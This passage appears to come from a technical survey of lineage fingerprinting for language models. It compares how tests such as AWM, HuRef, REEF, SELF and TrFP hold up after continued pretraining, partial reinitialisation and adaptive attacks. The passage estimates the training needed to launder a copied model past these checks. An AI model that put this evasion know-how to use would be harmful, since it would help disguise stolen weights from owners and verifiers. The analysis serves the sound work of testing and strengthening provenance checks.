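Published token counts sometimes combine several stages of training. Zeng and colleagues list 520 billion tokens for Code Llama-7B and 620 billion for its Python version. Meta made the Python version by training Code Llama further, so the second figure includes most of the first. Other papers round Code Llama's total to 500 billion.

Llemma's 700 billion tokens is also a cumulative figure. Llemma started from Code Llama-7B, not directly from Llama 2, so about 500 billion of those tokens come from Code Llama's training and only about 200 billion from Llemma's own. The lineage scores fit this history. Against Llama-2-7B, Code Llama has an AWM Z-score of 250.8 and Llemma has 250.3. Two separate training runs from Llama 2, one on code and one on mathematics, would be unlikely to produce such similar scores.

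The compute ratio of 0.35 given earlier for Llemma therefore covers both stages, relative to the 2 trillion tokens of Llama 2's pretraining. Somebody who already had Code Llama would need much less compute, since Llemma's own 200 billion tokens are 0.08 of the 2.5 trillion used to train Code Llama.

Alibaba reports that the Qwen2.5 pretraining dataset contains up to 18 trillion tokens. The ratio of continued to original pretraining tokens is therefore about 0.31 for Qwen2.5-Coder, which trained on an additional 5.5 trillion tokens, and about 0.06 for Qwen2.5-Math, which trained on an additional 1 trillion. Both ratios would be higher if the 7-billion-parameter model saw less than the full 18 trillion.

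### Six descendants of Llama-2-7B

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from REEF's, scored six descendants of Llama-2-7B with seven tests in *ATTNDIFF*. The amount of later training differs by a factor of 140,000 between the first and the last. ICS is HuRef's invariant score. AttnDiff compares how two models' attention shifts when a one-word change reverses a prompt's meaning.

| Descendant | Added tokens | PCS | ICS | Logits | REEF | AttnDiff | LLMmap | ProFlingo |
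|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Vicuna | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.939 | 0.731 | 0.703 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.530 | 0.511 | 0.783 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
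| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.637 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

The two weight fingerprint scores, PCS and ICS, barely change over the first 1.8 billion tokens of continued pretraining but fall to about 0.5 by 500 billion. ICS is no more stable than PCS here because it is invariant only to changes that preserve the model's function, such as shuffles, and training changes that function.

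Chinese-LLaMA-2 doesn't fit a simple curve of drift against tokens. After only 13 billion tokens, its ICS and logits scores fall much further than its PCS. Its developers also enlarged the vocabulary to handle Chinese, which may have affected the two tests that depend on particular tokens.

A score of 0.51 is still well above what HuRef usually gives unrelated models. But when Chen and colleagues ran HuRef on 27 pairs of independent models, Llama-2-7B scored 0.385 against DeepSeek-LLM-7B, though nobody believes the two are related. No other pair scored above 0.09. The 0.385 outlier makes it hard to set a threshold above the scores of all unrelated pairs but well below Code Llama's.

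The behavioural fingerprints follow a different pattern. LLMmap scores Code Llama higher than Vicuna, although Vicuna had less than a thousandth as much training. This is probably because Vicuna was trained to chat, which changes the style of every reply, while Code Llama still completes text as a base model does. ProFlingo, which searches for prompts that make the parent give a preset answer, scored only 0.24 even on the lightly trained finance model, so more training could not lower its score much.

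AttnDiff, which compares how attention maps shift when one word changes, stays above 0.98 throughout. In a version that compared plain attention maps, Code Llama fell to 0.51 and Llemma to 0.29. Unrelated models scored about 0.4 on that version, higher than Llemma. Comparing the shifts solves that problem, but a high score is evidence of descent only if unrelated models score low. Zhang and colleagues report scores below 0.22 for unrelated models. Yet the precision they report at a cut-off of 0.25 implies that 8 of their 33 unrelated models scored higher, and Tang and colleagues measured a mean of 0.75 for unrelated pairs with the same test.

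### The centered residual signature on Code Llama

Thakur and Khoury also used their signature to compare Code Llama with Llama-2-7B. Code Llama scored 0.336, which is far above every independent model they tried but about two-thirds below the Llama 2 chat model's 0.995.

A loss of about that size is expected from a test that multiplies two matrices. Suppose random drift has reduced the cosine similarity between each matrix and its original to $c$. The cosine for their product then falls to roughly $c^2$, because the product keeps its old value only if both factors do. Code Llama's PCS of 0.53 gives a $c^2$ of 0.28, not far from 0.336. The agreement is rough because PCS averages over all the weights, not only the feed-forward ones.

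In their small GPT-2 experiment, the same signature hardly changed after a similar relative amount of training. The original models trained for three epochs (passes over the data) and their fine-tuned descendants for one more, a compute ratio of about 0.33, and the descendants scored 0.980. Code Llama scored far lower, even though its ratio was only 0.25. The small models continued on the same children's stories with a reduced learning rate, which controls the size of each step, while Code Llama trained on a new kind of text for far more steps. The compute ratio is a good measure of how much compute a launderer uses, but it doesn't predict how much the weights will change.

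### Ten descendants in AWM's testbed

Zeng and colleagues included ten models with long continued pretraining. The last column converts AWM's Z-scores to similarities on the same scale as for the pruned models. A direct measurement by Chen and colleagues provides a check on that conversion. They got an AWM similarity of 66.7% on Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and the Z-score of a fine-tuned Mixtral converts to about 67%.

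| Descendant | Parent | Added tokens | HuRef (Z) | REEF (Z) | AWM (Z) | AWM similarity, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | Llama-2-7B | 520 billion | 9.4 | 1.31 | 251 | 71% |
| Code Llama Python | Llama-2-7B | 620 billion | 9.2 | 1.77 | 253 | 71% |
| Llemma | Llama-2-7B | 700 billion | 8.2 | 1.66 | 250 | 71% |
| CodeGemma-2B | Gemma-2B | 500 billion | 29.0 | 0.32 | 198 | 56% |
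| CodeGemma-7B | Gemma-7B | 500 billion | 39.5 | 1.52 | 269 | 76% |
| Qwen2-Math | Qwen2-7B | 700 billion | 1.0 | 1.09 | 183 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 trillion | 0.3 | 1.04 | 178 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5 trillion | 0.6 | 1.29 | 135 | 38% |
| Code Llama-70B | Llama-2-70B | 520 billion | 3.4 | 1.93 | 241 | 68% |
| Code Llama-70B Python | Llama-2-70B | 620 billion | 2.8 | 1.92 | 233 | 66% |

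Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B leaves AWM's Z-score at about 355, or nearly 100% similarity. Qwen2.5-Coder's similarity of 38% is much lower, but no unrelated pair in the testbed exceeded 1.5%. At a 1% false positive rate, AWM detected all ten models. PCS detected six, HuRef five and REEF two, and a fingerprint based on the standard deviations of the attention weights detected three. Several published tests therefore fail at these amounts of training.

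HuRef almost certainly missed the three Qwen models and the two 70-billion-parameter ones, since those five have its lowest Z-scores. It recognised both CodeGemma models easily, although they were trained on about as many extra tokens as Code Llama. Differences in learning rate and data between developers probably matter more than the token count. In the AWM column, too, CodeGemma-2B lost more similarity in 500 billion tokens than Code Llama Python did in 620 billion.

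For the Qwen models, comparison with unrelated pairs probably overstates the margin. Chen and colleagues also ran AWM on pairs of different-sized models from the same series, which share a design and a training pipeline but, as far as is publicly known, no weights. Most scored close to zero, but Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored 8.4%. That is more than five times the highest unrelated score in AWM's testbed and more than twice the score of Llama-3.2-1B, a genuine descendant of Llama-3-8B. Qwen2.5-Coder still scores about 4.5 times as high as the Qwen3 pair, compared with 25 times as high as the unrelated pairs.

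As with the smallest pruned models, the Z-scores for CodeGemma-2B and the 70-billion-parameter models borrow a null distribution from models of other sizes.

### REEF's high score and poor separation

The AttnDiff paper reports a REEF score of 0.995 for Code Llama, but the AWM paper reports a REEF Z-score of only 1.31. The Z-score is low mostly because unrelated models also score high and their scores vary widely, so even a perfect match would get a Z-score just under 2. The two models that REEF detected are presumably the 70-billion-parameter ones, whose Z-scores correspond to about 99%.

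Code Llama's score also differs between the papers, since a Z-score of 1.31 corresponds to about 0.82, well below 0.995. CodeGemma-2B's Z-score of 0.32 corresponds to either 0.54 or 0.36, because Zeng and colleagues publish only absolute values. So REEF scores do fall for some models after long training.

REEF did much better in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, with an AUROC of 0.987 on 36 related and 33 unrelated models, against 0.778 in the AWM paper. None of their unrelated models scored above 0.5. However, the precision and recall they report for PCS imply that four of the "unrelated" models have a PCS above 0.9. Independently trained weights are nearly perpendicular and could not score that high, so some labels or scores in the pool are probably wrong. The AWM result deserves more weight, and it agrees with what Tang and colleagues found.

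### Estimating the amount of later training

Chen and colleagues tried to go beyond a verdict of related or unrelated and measure how much training separates two models with the same base. For each weight matrix they take the 256 strongest output directions, stored as the columns of a matrix $U$, and compute

$$C=U_a^\top U_b$$

for models $a$ and $b$. The singular values of $C$ are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. They equal 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if the spaces are perpendicular. The score for a layer is the average of the three smallest, so it captures the worst alignment. They then average the three worst layers for each kind of matrix, and finally average over the kinds.

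For a controlled test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. Each portion contained the smaller ones, and the learning rate stayed the same. As the portion grew, alignment with the base model fell from 0.976 to 0.935, 0.903 and 0.889. AWM, HuRef and the other weight tests stayed at 0.998 or higher on all four models, which makes them good for establishing descent but not for measuring how much training there was.

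Official releases, with larger and more varied training, scored lower. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an alignment of 0.814, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 0.632, and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B only 0.208.

The score depends heavily on the choice to use three directions. With only the single worst direction, the full Alpaca run scores 0.637, and with the worst twenty it scores 0.979. The order of the runs stays the same, but no particular value corresponds to a particular amount of training. Changes other than training also lower the score. Storing Qwen2.5-7B's weights in 4 bits gave 0.357, which a verifier could mistake for a sign of long training.

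The alignment of the K and V matrices stayed close to 1 after three kinds of post-training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Q, O and the feed-forward matrices moved much more, by amounts that depended on the method. Size may be part of the reason, because several heads in these models share one set of keys and values, which makes K and V much smaller than Q. If K also stays steady over long pretraining, that could help explain why AWM still works on Qwen2.5-Coder.

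That is an extrapolation, and so is any use of this score on models like Code Llama. Even if every Alpaca example were 300 tokens long, the largest controlled run would total under 50 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of Code Llama's training. The drop was already slowing, since going from 50% to 100% of the data lowered the score by only 0.014.

### Capability, and training beyond 5.5 trillion tokens

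Long continued pretraining is more likely to improve the model than the other disguises so far. Code Llama writes much better programs than Llama 2, and Llemma solves more mathematics problems than either. Utility therefore rises on the specialist task, but it could fall on others, because a model that sees mostly code for hundreds of billions of tokens gets less practice at everything else. The lineage studies compared these models' weights and signals but didn't measure their abilities, so the studies' figures can't be matched to any loss of general skill.

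A launderer who only has to defeat HuRef could do so with little compute, since Qwen2.5-Math was indistinguishable from an unrelated model on that test at a compute ratio of about 0.06. Defeating AWM would take more training than any of the ten models received. Qwen2.5-Math has about 50% similarity after 1 trillion tokens, and Qwen2.5-Coder has about 38% after 5.5 trillion. These two models were trained on different data, so any estimate of how much more training is needed is an extrapolation. If similarity fell linearly, it would reach 1.5%, the level of the highest unrelated pair in AWM's testbed, at around 19 trillion tokens. If it fell by a constant percentage per token, it would reach that level at around 59 trillion. Relative to Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens, those are compute ratios of about 1.1 and 3.3, so on either assumption the launderer could train a new model with less compute.

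Both estimates assume that the launderer trains the way Alibaba did. A higher learning rate would move the weights further per token, but it might damage the model, and repairing the damage would take more training.

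## Reinitialising and retraining part of the model

Continued pretraining disguises a model slowly because every weight starts at the parent's value and drifts away from it. A launderer can skip this process for some of the weights by replacing them with random numbers, like those a new model starts from, and then training until the model works again. The other weights are still inherited from the parent.

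The launderer can reinitialise whole layers, some of the neurons in each layer, or the embedding table. Overwriting the weights takes seconds, so nearly all the compute goes into retraining. The remaining weights influence what the new ones learn. If the launderer reinitialises layers 10 to 12, layer 13 is still tuned to the outputs of the parent's layer 12, and training usually reduces the errors fastest by making the new layers produce similar outputs. Although the new weights start from random numbers, they probably learn to do the same job as the old ones and to represent information in the same coordinates, which could leave a trace of the parent in them.

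### Removing watermarks from image classifiers

The early experiments on this idea tested watermarks, which an owner plants in a model before releasing it. A lineage test relies instead on traces left by ordinary training.

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, watermarked ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, by training it to give preset random labels to 100 abstract images. Among classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an unmarked one gave the preset label to 7% of the abstract images and a marked one to all of them. They then fine-tuned the marked models in four ways, two of which began by replacing the output layer's weights with random ones. The attacker had the original training data and as many epochs as the original training, so retraining the whole network had a compute ratio of about 1. A watermark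 planted during the original training survived all four almost intact, but one added to a finished model weakened sharply when the attacker reset the output layer and retrained the whole network.

They also moved marked models to a new task, which normally requires a new output layer. To check the watermark, they put the original output layer back on the retrained network. After 20 epochs on STL-10, another image dataset, a model first trained on CIFAR-10 still gave the preset label to 72% of the abstract images. A model moved from ImageNet's 1,000 classes to CIFAR-10 did so for 24%, against about 0.1% for guessing. Since the old layer still partly worked, the rest of the network must have kept much of its internal coordinate system. A verifier could try the same test on a language model by replacing the suspect's output matrix with the parent's.

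*Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and Woo, 2020) targets the neurons that carry the watermark. The attack estimates what the owner's trigger images look like, finds the neurons that respond much more strongly to those estimates than to ordinary images, and sets the weights leading into those neurons to zero. It then retrains the network with correct labels. The attacker had 10.8% of the training images for the ResNet-18 models and 0.6%, a few dozen per class, for the others. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results after one round. Its last column shows the highest rate at which an unmarked model gave the preset labels by chance.

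| Watermark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Watermark before | Watermark after | Unmarked models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text over part of the image | 90.24% | 87.65% | 100% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Noise over the image | 89.01% | 84.14% | 100% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Unrelated images | 89.77% | 85.34% | 99.94% | 16% | 52% |
| Adi and colleagues' scheme, added to a finished model | 91.55% | 88.25% | 100% | 7% | 12% |
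| Adi and colleagues' scheme, planted in training | 91.85% | 84.73% | 100% | 7% | 12% |

In every case the watermark fell below the level that an unmarked model can reach, while utility dropped by 2.6 to 7.1 percentage points. These figures are approximate because the paper's text and table disagree on the starting accuracy of some of these models (about 73% in the text, about 90% in the table). The 52% for unrelated images is a problem for the owner even before any attack, because a watermark check, like a lineage test, needs a null distribution.

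Aiken and colleagues kept the weights of the reset neurons at zero, so their method is closer to pruning than to reinitialisation. In ResNet-18 they reset neurons only in the second half of the network, because resetting many early layers hurt performance by giving later layers signals they had not been trained to receive. Repeated rounds did more harm to more complex models.

*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed how robust image-classifier watermarks are. According to Thakur and Khoury's summary, none of the schemes reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning.

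All of these are watermark tests on small image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about whether partial resetting hides descent. A watermark is one added behaviour, which a network can lose while most of its weights stay close to the parent's. Lineage tests that examine the weights use patterns present in every block. A direct weight fingerprint would probably still identify Aiken and colleagues' laundered classifiers as copies.

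### Copying some blocks into an independent model

The closest lineage experiment is Thakur and Khoury's test of layer grafts. They used two reference networks, small MLPs with 16 blocks, and two independently trained donor networks for each. They replaced 0, 4, 8, 12 or all 16 of each donor's blocks with blocks from its reference, giving 20 pairs, and labelled a pair related if at least 8 blocks came from the reference.

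The table shows how well each test ranked related pairs above unrelated ones, and the Spearman correlation between the test's score and the share of copied blocks. SVCCA compares the main directions in two models' activations, and IPGuard compares two models' outputs on inputs near a decision boundary.

| Test | AUROC | Rank correlation with share copied |
|---|---|---|
| Centered residual signature | 0.98 | 0.96 |
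| Aligned Frobenius distance | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Weight cosine | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Singular-value distance | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SVCCA | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| CKA | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| IPGuard | 0.05 | −0.83 |

The correlation of 0.96 is close to the maximum, because there are four pairs for each number of copied blocks, and these ties limit even a perfect test to 0.98 or 0.99. With 12 related and 8 unrelated pairs, an AUROC of 0.98 means that the test ranked an unrelated pair above a related one in about two of the 96 comparisons. The simpler weight tests did slightly better than the signature because nobody had shuffled or rescaled the copied blocks.

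The labels are a problem when applying this to laundering. A network with 4 of its 16 blocks copied counts as unrelated, although it contains another model's weights. The AUROC therefore measures whether a test ranks half-copied networks above quarter-copied ones, not whether it detects a quarter-copied one.

The grafts probably didn't work as models either. Thakur and Khoury don't report the grafts' utility and did no retraining after copying. IPGuard's result suggests damage, since the more blocks a network shared with the reference, the less its outputs resembled the reference's. This is probably because the donor's input and output layers stayed in place and used different coordinates from the copied blocks.

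Partial reinitialisation is different because the new blocks learn within the parent's coordinates. Thakur and Khoury write that their signature does not survive reinitialisation, but their evidence is that independently trained models, which have their own coordinates, score near zero. A block retrained between the parent's old blocks might recover some similarity to the one it replaced. If so, the graft results understate how well the signature would detect a partly reinitialised model.

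A second set of 20 pairs blended each reference weight with the corresponding donor weight, in proportions from 0 to 100%. The signature again tracked the reference's share, with an AUROC of 1.00 and a correlation of 0.96. Singular-value distance, which was nearly perfect on the grafts, fell to an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

### What an average score hides

The lineage score averages the signature's similarity over all matched blocks. Suppose a launderer reinitialises some blocks of a 32-block model, and that inherited blocks score 0.98 each (the mean for the fine-tuned GPT-2 models) and fresh ones score 0. The lineage score is then 0.98 times the fraction of blocks inherited. AWM also averages over layers, so its score can be calculated the same way if inherited layers score 100%, fresh ones score 0 and the embeddings are intact.

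| Share of blocks wiped | Blocks inherited | Signature score | AWM similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 24 | 0.735 | 75% |
| Half | 16 | 0.490 | 50% |
| Three quarters | 8 | 0.245 | 25% |

None of these averages shows whether a model was partly reinitialised or only trained further. CodeGemma-7B has an AWM similarity of about 76% to its parent and Qwen2.5-Math about 50%, both after long continued pretraining with nothing reinitialised. Code Llama's signature score is 0.336, almost the same as the 0.337 that a model with 11 untouched blocks and 21 reinitialised ones would get.

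Per-block scores would easily separate these two cases. Code Llama's 32 blocks should all have moderate scores, while the partly reset model would have 11 near 1 and 21 near 0. The method already computes these scores before averaging them, but a verifier would have to report them separately. Thakur and Khoury present per-block scores as a strength of their method, but they concede in their limitations section that the lineage score doesn't show which blocks were inherited.

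The average is good enough just to detect inheritance when unrelated models score very low. One untouched block out of 32 contributes $0.98/32$, or about 0.03, to the signature score, while the highest of the seven independent models tested against Llama-2-7B scored 0.0004. With AWM, one untouched layer contributes about 3.1%, twice the highest similarity of any unrelated pair in its testbed. The margin is narrower for small networks. In a set of 24-block MLPs, unrelated pairs scored as high as 0.20, so a model that inherited a quarter of its blocks would barely stand out.

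Per-block scores don't help if the launderer wipes neurons in every block. The branch product is a sum with one term for each hidden unit,

$$M=\sum_k o_k\,i_k^\top ,$$

where $i_k$ holds the unit's incoming weights and $o_k$ its outgoing ones. Replacing half of the units replaces half of the terms. If the units contribute about equally, every block's similarity falls to around 0.5, which looks like ordinary drift. Matching individual neurons, as *Git Re-Basin* does, would still find that half of them have a near-perfect partner in the parent.

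### Which weights each test reads

Most weight tests use only some of the model's matrices, so reinitialising part of the model affects a test only if the test uses that part. The parameter shares below are calculated from Llama-2-7B's dimensions.

| Test | What it reads | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| PCS | every weight | 100% |
| Centered residual signature | up and down matrices in every block | 43% |
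| AWM | embeddings for the alignment, then Q and K in every layer | 2% and 16% |
| SELF | Q and K in the first eight layers | 4% |
| HuRef, as computed in the REEF paper | embeddings of sample tokens, and the last two layers | 8% |
| REEF | activations at layer 18 | none directly |

A test that reads only a few fixed layers can miss a copy in which those layers have been reinitialised and retrained, even if the rest are untouched. SELF would be vulnerable to changes in the first quarter of the network, and this version of HuRef to changes at the end. Scoring every layer removes this weakness. Testing both the attention and the feed-forward matrices also helps, because a model with reinitialised Q and K matrices in every layer would still have the parent's feed-forward blocks.

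REEF would probably still work if much of the model were reset, since the remaining weights push the reinitialised ones towards reproducing the parent's activations. But it also gives high scores to unrelated models, which limits the value of this robustness.

AWM depends on the embedding table more than its 2% share suggests, because it uses the embeddings to align the models before comparing their Q and K matrices. If a launderer replaced the embeddings with unrelated ones, the alignment would produce a meaningless order. AWM would then apply that order to the unchanged Q and K matrices and probably score them as unrelated. Changing to a vocabulary with no tokens in common would have the same effect, since the alignment would have no rows to compare.

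Zeng and colleagues reinitialised neither the embedding table nor any layer in their experiments. In their matching step, 100 shared tokens were enough, but all of them had inherited embeddings. Retrained embeddings might come to resemble the old ones, because the layers above still use the same kind of information from each coordinate.

A verifier has other ways to compare the models. If the launderer hasn't reordered the residual stream, the verifier can compare Q and K directly, without an alignment. If the launderer has reordered it, the verifier can find the alignment from the output matrix, which has one row per token and, as the AWM paper's algebra shows, carries the same reordering and sign flips as the embeddings. In Llama-2-7B the two matrices are separate, so wiping one leaves the other intact. Many small models use a single matrix for both, and for those the verifier would have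 to work from the layers themselves.

### Compute and lost capability

Neither Thakur and Khoury nor Zeng and colleagues ran their test on a partly reset and retrained language model, so their papers do not measure how many tokens the retraining takes or how much capability the model recovers.

Retraining takes about as much compute per token as pretraining, or somewhat less if the launderer freezes the early layers, because the backward pass that computes the weight changes can stop at the lowest layer being trained. Retraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, the amount that Sheared-LLaMA received after pruning, would give a compute ratio of about 0.025 relative to Llama 2's 2 trillion. But the pruning method chose what to remove so as to do little damage, and everything it kept was already trained. A model with half its layers reinitialised has much more to relearn, so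 it would probably need more than 50 billion tokens.

Reinitialising every weight is the same as training from scratch, so the ratio is 1. Any reduction in training comes from keeping inherited weights, which are also what weight tests are designed to detect.

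## Training a model directly against the test

Shuffling weights, pruning layers and training further all lower a lineage score only as a side effect. A launderer who knows how the test works can instead compute the score during training and train the model to lower it. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack. Evaluators usually give the attacker the parent's weights and the test's full procedure, following Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

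### The objective and its weighting

Lowering the score alone is easy, since random weights would do it. The attacker also has to protect the model's capability, and so minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,S(\theta,\theta_{\text{parent}}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the suspect model's weights, $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is an ordinary training loss, such as the error in predicting the next token, and $S$ is the similarity score. The method needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, as cosines, vector lengths and singular values generally do.

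The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight training gives to lowering the test score relative to predicting well. At $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary fine-tuning, and at a large $\lambda$ training can make predictions much worse to lower the score slightly. Evaluators repeat the attack with several values of $\lambda$ to find the point where the score crosses the test's threshold. The capability lost at that point is the utility loss from evading the test.

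### A successful attack on toy networks

Thakur and Khoury attacked their own test, the centered residual signature, which compares products of feed-forward matrices. They used MLPs with 24 blocks and a width of 64, and searched for a change $\Delta$ to the reference model $A$ that minimises

$$\mathcal L(A,A+\Delta)+\lambda\,\lVert f_{A+\Delta}(X)-f_A(X)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\lambda$ multiplies the other term, so a small value means a strong attack. The second term also keeps the network's outputs close to the reference model's on the inputs $X$. This is stricter than a launderer needs, since a disguised model can answer differently as long as it answers well.

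An independent network trained on the same task scored 0.084 against the reference, which sets the level that the attack has to reach.

| $\lambda$ | Lineage score | Evaluation loss | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.91 or higher | 0.69 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.70 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.77 | 12% |
| 0 | 0.053 | 39.5 | model destroyed |

Thakur and Khoury report a 1.5% performance loss for reaching the unrelated level and a 12% loss for getting reliably below it. A launderer would only have to accept the smaller loss, because their rule requires a related model to outscore every independent one, and the laundered model's 0.083 is already below the independent network's 0.084. That threshold also rests on a single independent network. In their other set of 24-block MLPs, unrelated pairs scored as high as 0.20, and with that threshold the attack could have stopped earlier.

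So the attack worked, with little downside. It is much less clear whether it would work on a large language model. Models unrelated to Llama-2-7B scored at most 0.0004, so a launderer would have to remove nearly all of the similarity, whereas the toy attack never got below 0.053, even when it didn't have to keep the network working. That floor is probably due to the toy network's small size, because the test picks the most favourable pairing of blocks and chance similarities are larger in narrow networks. A large model also has far more weights that an attacker could change without much effect on its outputs. Thakur and Khoury say the result doesn't establish robustness to other attacks, architectures, utility measures or optimization budgets.

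### Two attacks on SELF

SELF's score is the distance between two models, measured on the singular values and eigenvalues of their attention matrices, so an attacker tries to raise it above the threshold of 24. In the SELF paper, Zhang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B in two ways, using four random seeds for each.

The untargeted attack only tries to get away from the parent. Its evasion term is

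$$\frac{1}{\lVert F_T-F_S\rVert_1+\epsilon},$$

where $F_T$ and $F_S$ are the fingerprints of the parent and the suspect model, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To protect capability, they multiplied this term by 0.1 and added the next-token loss on WikiText-2. They measured the damage by perplexity, and treated 60 or more as unacceptable because older recurrent networks already do better than that on PTB, a standard collection of news text. By step 9 the model had become much worse, but its distance from the parent was still below 17.

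In the targeted attack, impersonation, the attacker trains the copy to match the fingerprint of an unrelated model, here Qwen2.5-7B, so that a verifier would trace it to the wrong parent. After 15 steps, the copy's perplexity on PTB had reached 4,071, so it was useless. Its distance from Qwen2.5-7B was still about 52.7, compared with 57.4 for the original Llama-2-7B, and its distance from its real parent was only about 6.1.

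The attacks were weak, so these results are weaker evidence for SELF than they look. The evasion term of the untargeted attack shrinks as the distance grows. At a distance of 17 it adds only $0.1/17$, or about 0.006, to the total loss. Increasing the distance to 24 would lower the total by less than 0.002, while a language model's next-token loss is typically around 2, so the combined objective barely rewarded going further. A model that collapses within 15 steps was probably trained with steps that were too large, in which case the collapse is little evidence of how much capability a model must lose to evade the test.

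Ordinary training can move a model further from its parent than the attack did. After long continued pretraining, Qwen2.5-Coder has a distance of 20.98 from Qwen2.5-7B and still works, whereas the attack ruined its model and reached a smaller distance. Qwen2.5 is a different family from the one under attack, but the example shows that capable models with high distances exist, even though the attack didn't find one.

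### How TrFP compares two models

TrFP, the test by Tang and colleagues, compares how each layer moves the signal, not where the signal is. The verifier runs a probe text through the model and records the residual-stream vector of the last token after every layer. With $h_0$ for the vector before the first layer and $h_{\ell+1}$ for the vector after layer $\ell$, TrFP computes three numbers for each layer:

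$$\rho_\ell=\frac{\lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert},\qquad \delta_\ell=\rho_\ell-\rho_{\ell-1},\qquad e_\ell=\lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_0\rVert .$$

The number $\rho$ is the length of a layer's update divided by the length of its input, $\delta$ is the change in $\rho$ since the previous layer (0 for the first layer), and $e$ is the distance from the starting point. Suppose a model of width 2 starts at $(3,4)$, moves to $(3,8)$ after one layer and to $(6,8)$ after the next. The first update has length 4 and its input has length 5, so $\rho=0.8$. The second update has length 3 and its input has length 8.54, so $\rho=0.35$ and $\delta=-0.45$. After the second layer, $e=5$.

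At a given layer, much of each raw number's value is common to all the texts, so the raw numbers can't identify a parent. TrFP therefore subtracts each layer's average over the probe texts, then divides each of the three numbers by its typical spread across the whole model. The results show which texts a given layer moved more or less than usual. For each text and layer, the verifier computes the cosine similarity between the two models' sets of three numbers, then averages these similarities to get the score. The score lies between −1 and 1, and 0.5 or more means the models are related. When one model has more layers, the verifier compares layers at the same relative depth.

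All three numbers depend only on lengths, so no reordering or rotation of the residual stream changes them, including the general rotation that would probably defeat AWM. A constant scale factor also cancels, in $\rho$ by division and in $e$ when the verifier divides by the spread.

TrFP gave Code Llama 0.9993 and Llemma 0.9995 against Llama-2-7B, and the two Sheared-LLaMA models 0.885 and 0.910. Low-precision copies of three other models scored only 0.88 on average. This is strange, because lowering precision changes a model's behaviour much less than Code Llama's 500 billion tokens of training did. Differences between the model families might explain part of this.

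### Attacking TrFP with its probes kept private

Tang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the method but not the owner's probe set, which served as the key. The owner's probes were 200 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. The attacker used 200 questions from TruthfulQA instead, and fine-tuned Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on the Alpaca instructions for 1,000 steps. The TrFP score on these substitute probes was added to the loss with a weight $\lambda$ of 0, 1, 5 or 10. The training used LoRA, which adjusts small low-rank additions to the weight matrices and leaves the matrices themselves fixed.

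The score fell rapidly towards −1 on the attacker's own probes but stayed above 0.5 throughout on the owner's probes, in both models and at every strength. Raising $\lambda$ lowered the score on the owner's probes a little at first and then hardly at all, while capability dropped more and more. On Falcon3-7B, raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 10 barely lowered the score but caused a substantial further loss of capability.

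This is the best evidence that a secret probe set helps, because the same training completely defeated the test wherever the attacker could see the inputs. But the size of the benefit depends on how the attacker chose the substitutes. Unrelated models average 0.25, so a score of −1 shows that the model had learned an unnatural response to 200 particular questions. Those questions were a fixed set from one benchmark, which makes them a narrow substitute. An attacker could use a wider range of texts, which are free, and models usually memorise less when they train on more varied examples. Tang and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

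### Leaked and replaced probes in AttnDiff

AttnDiff changes one word in a prompt and applies CKA to the resulting shifts in attention. In the AttnDiff paper, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens if part of the probe set leaks. They took two related Gemma-2 models and a pool of 60 probe pairs, and gave the attacker 12 to 48 of the pairs and 96 steps of LoRA training. They then scored the attacked model on the leaked pairs, the rest of the pool, and 60 new pairs, and measured its capability by perplexity and next-token accuracy on WikiText-2.

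| Leaked pairs | Score on leaked pairs | Score on the rest of the pool | Score on new pairs | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.738 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 22.0 | 41.6% |
| 24 | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.990 | 22.3 | 41.0% |
| 36 | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.988 | 23.1 | 40.8% |
| 48 | 0.917 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 23.7 | 40.3% |

Before the attack, the suspect model had a perplexity of 27.7 and an accuracy of 40.0% on this text, so every attacked model was better than the original. The fair comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of steps, which lowered perplexity to about 19.8. The attacked models' perplexity was 10% to 20% higher than that.

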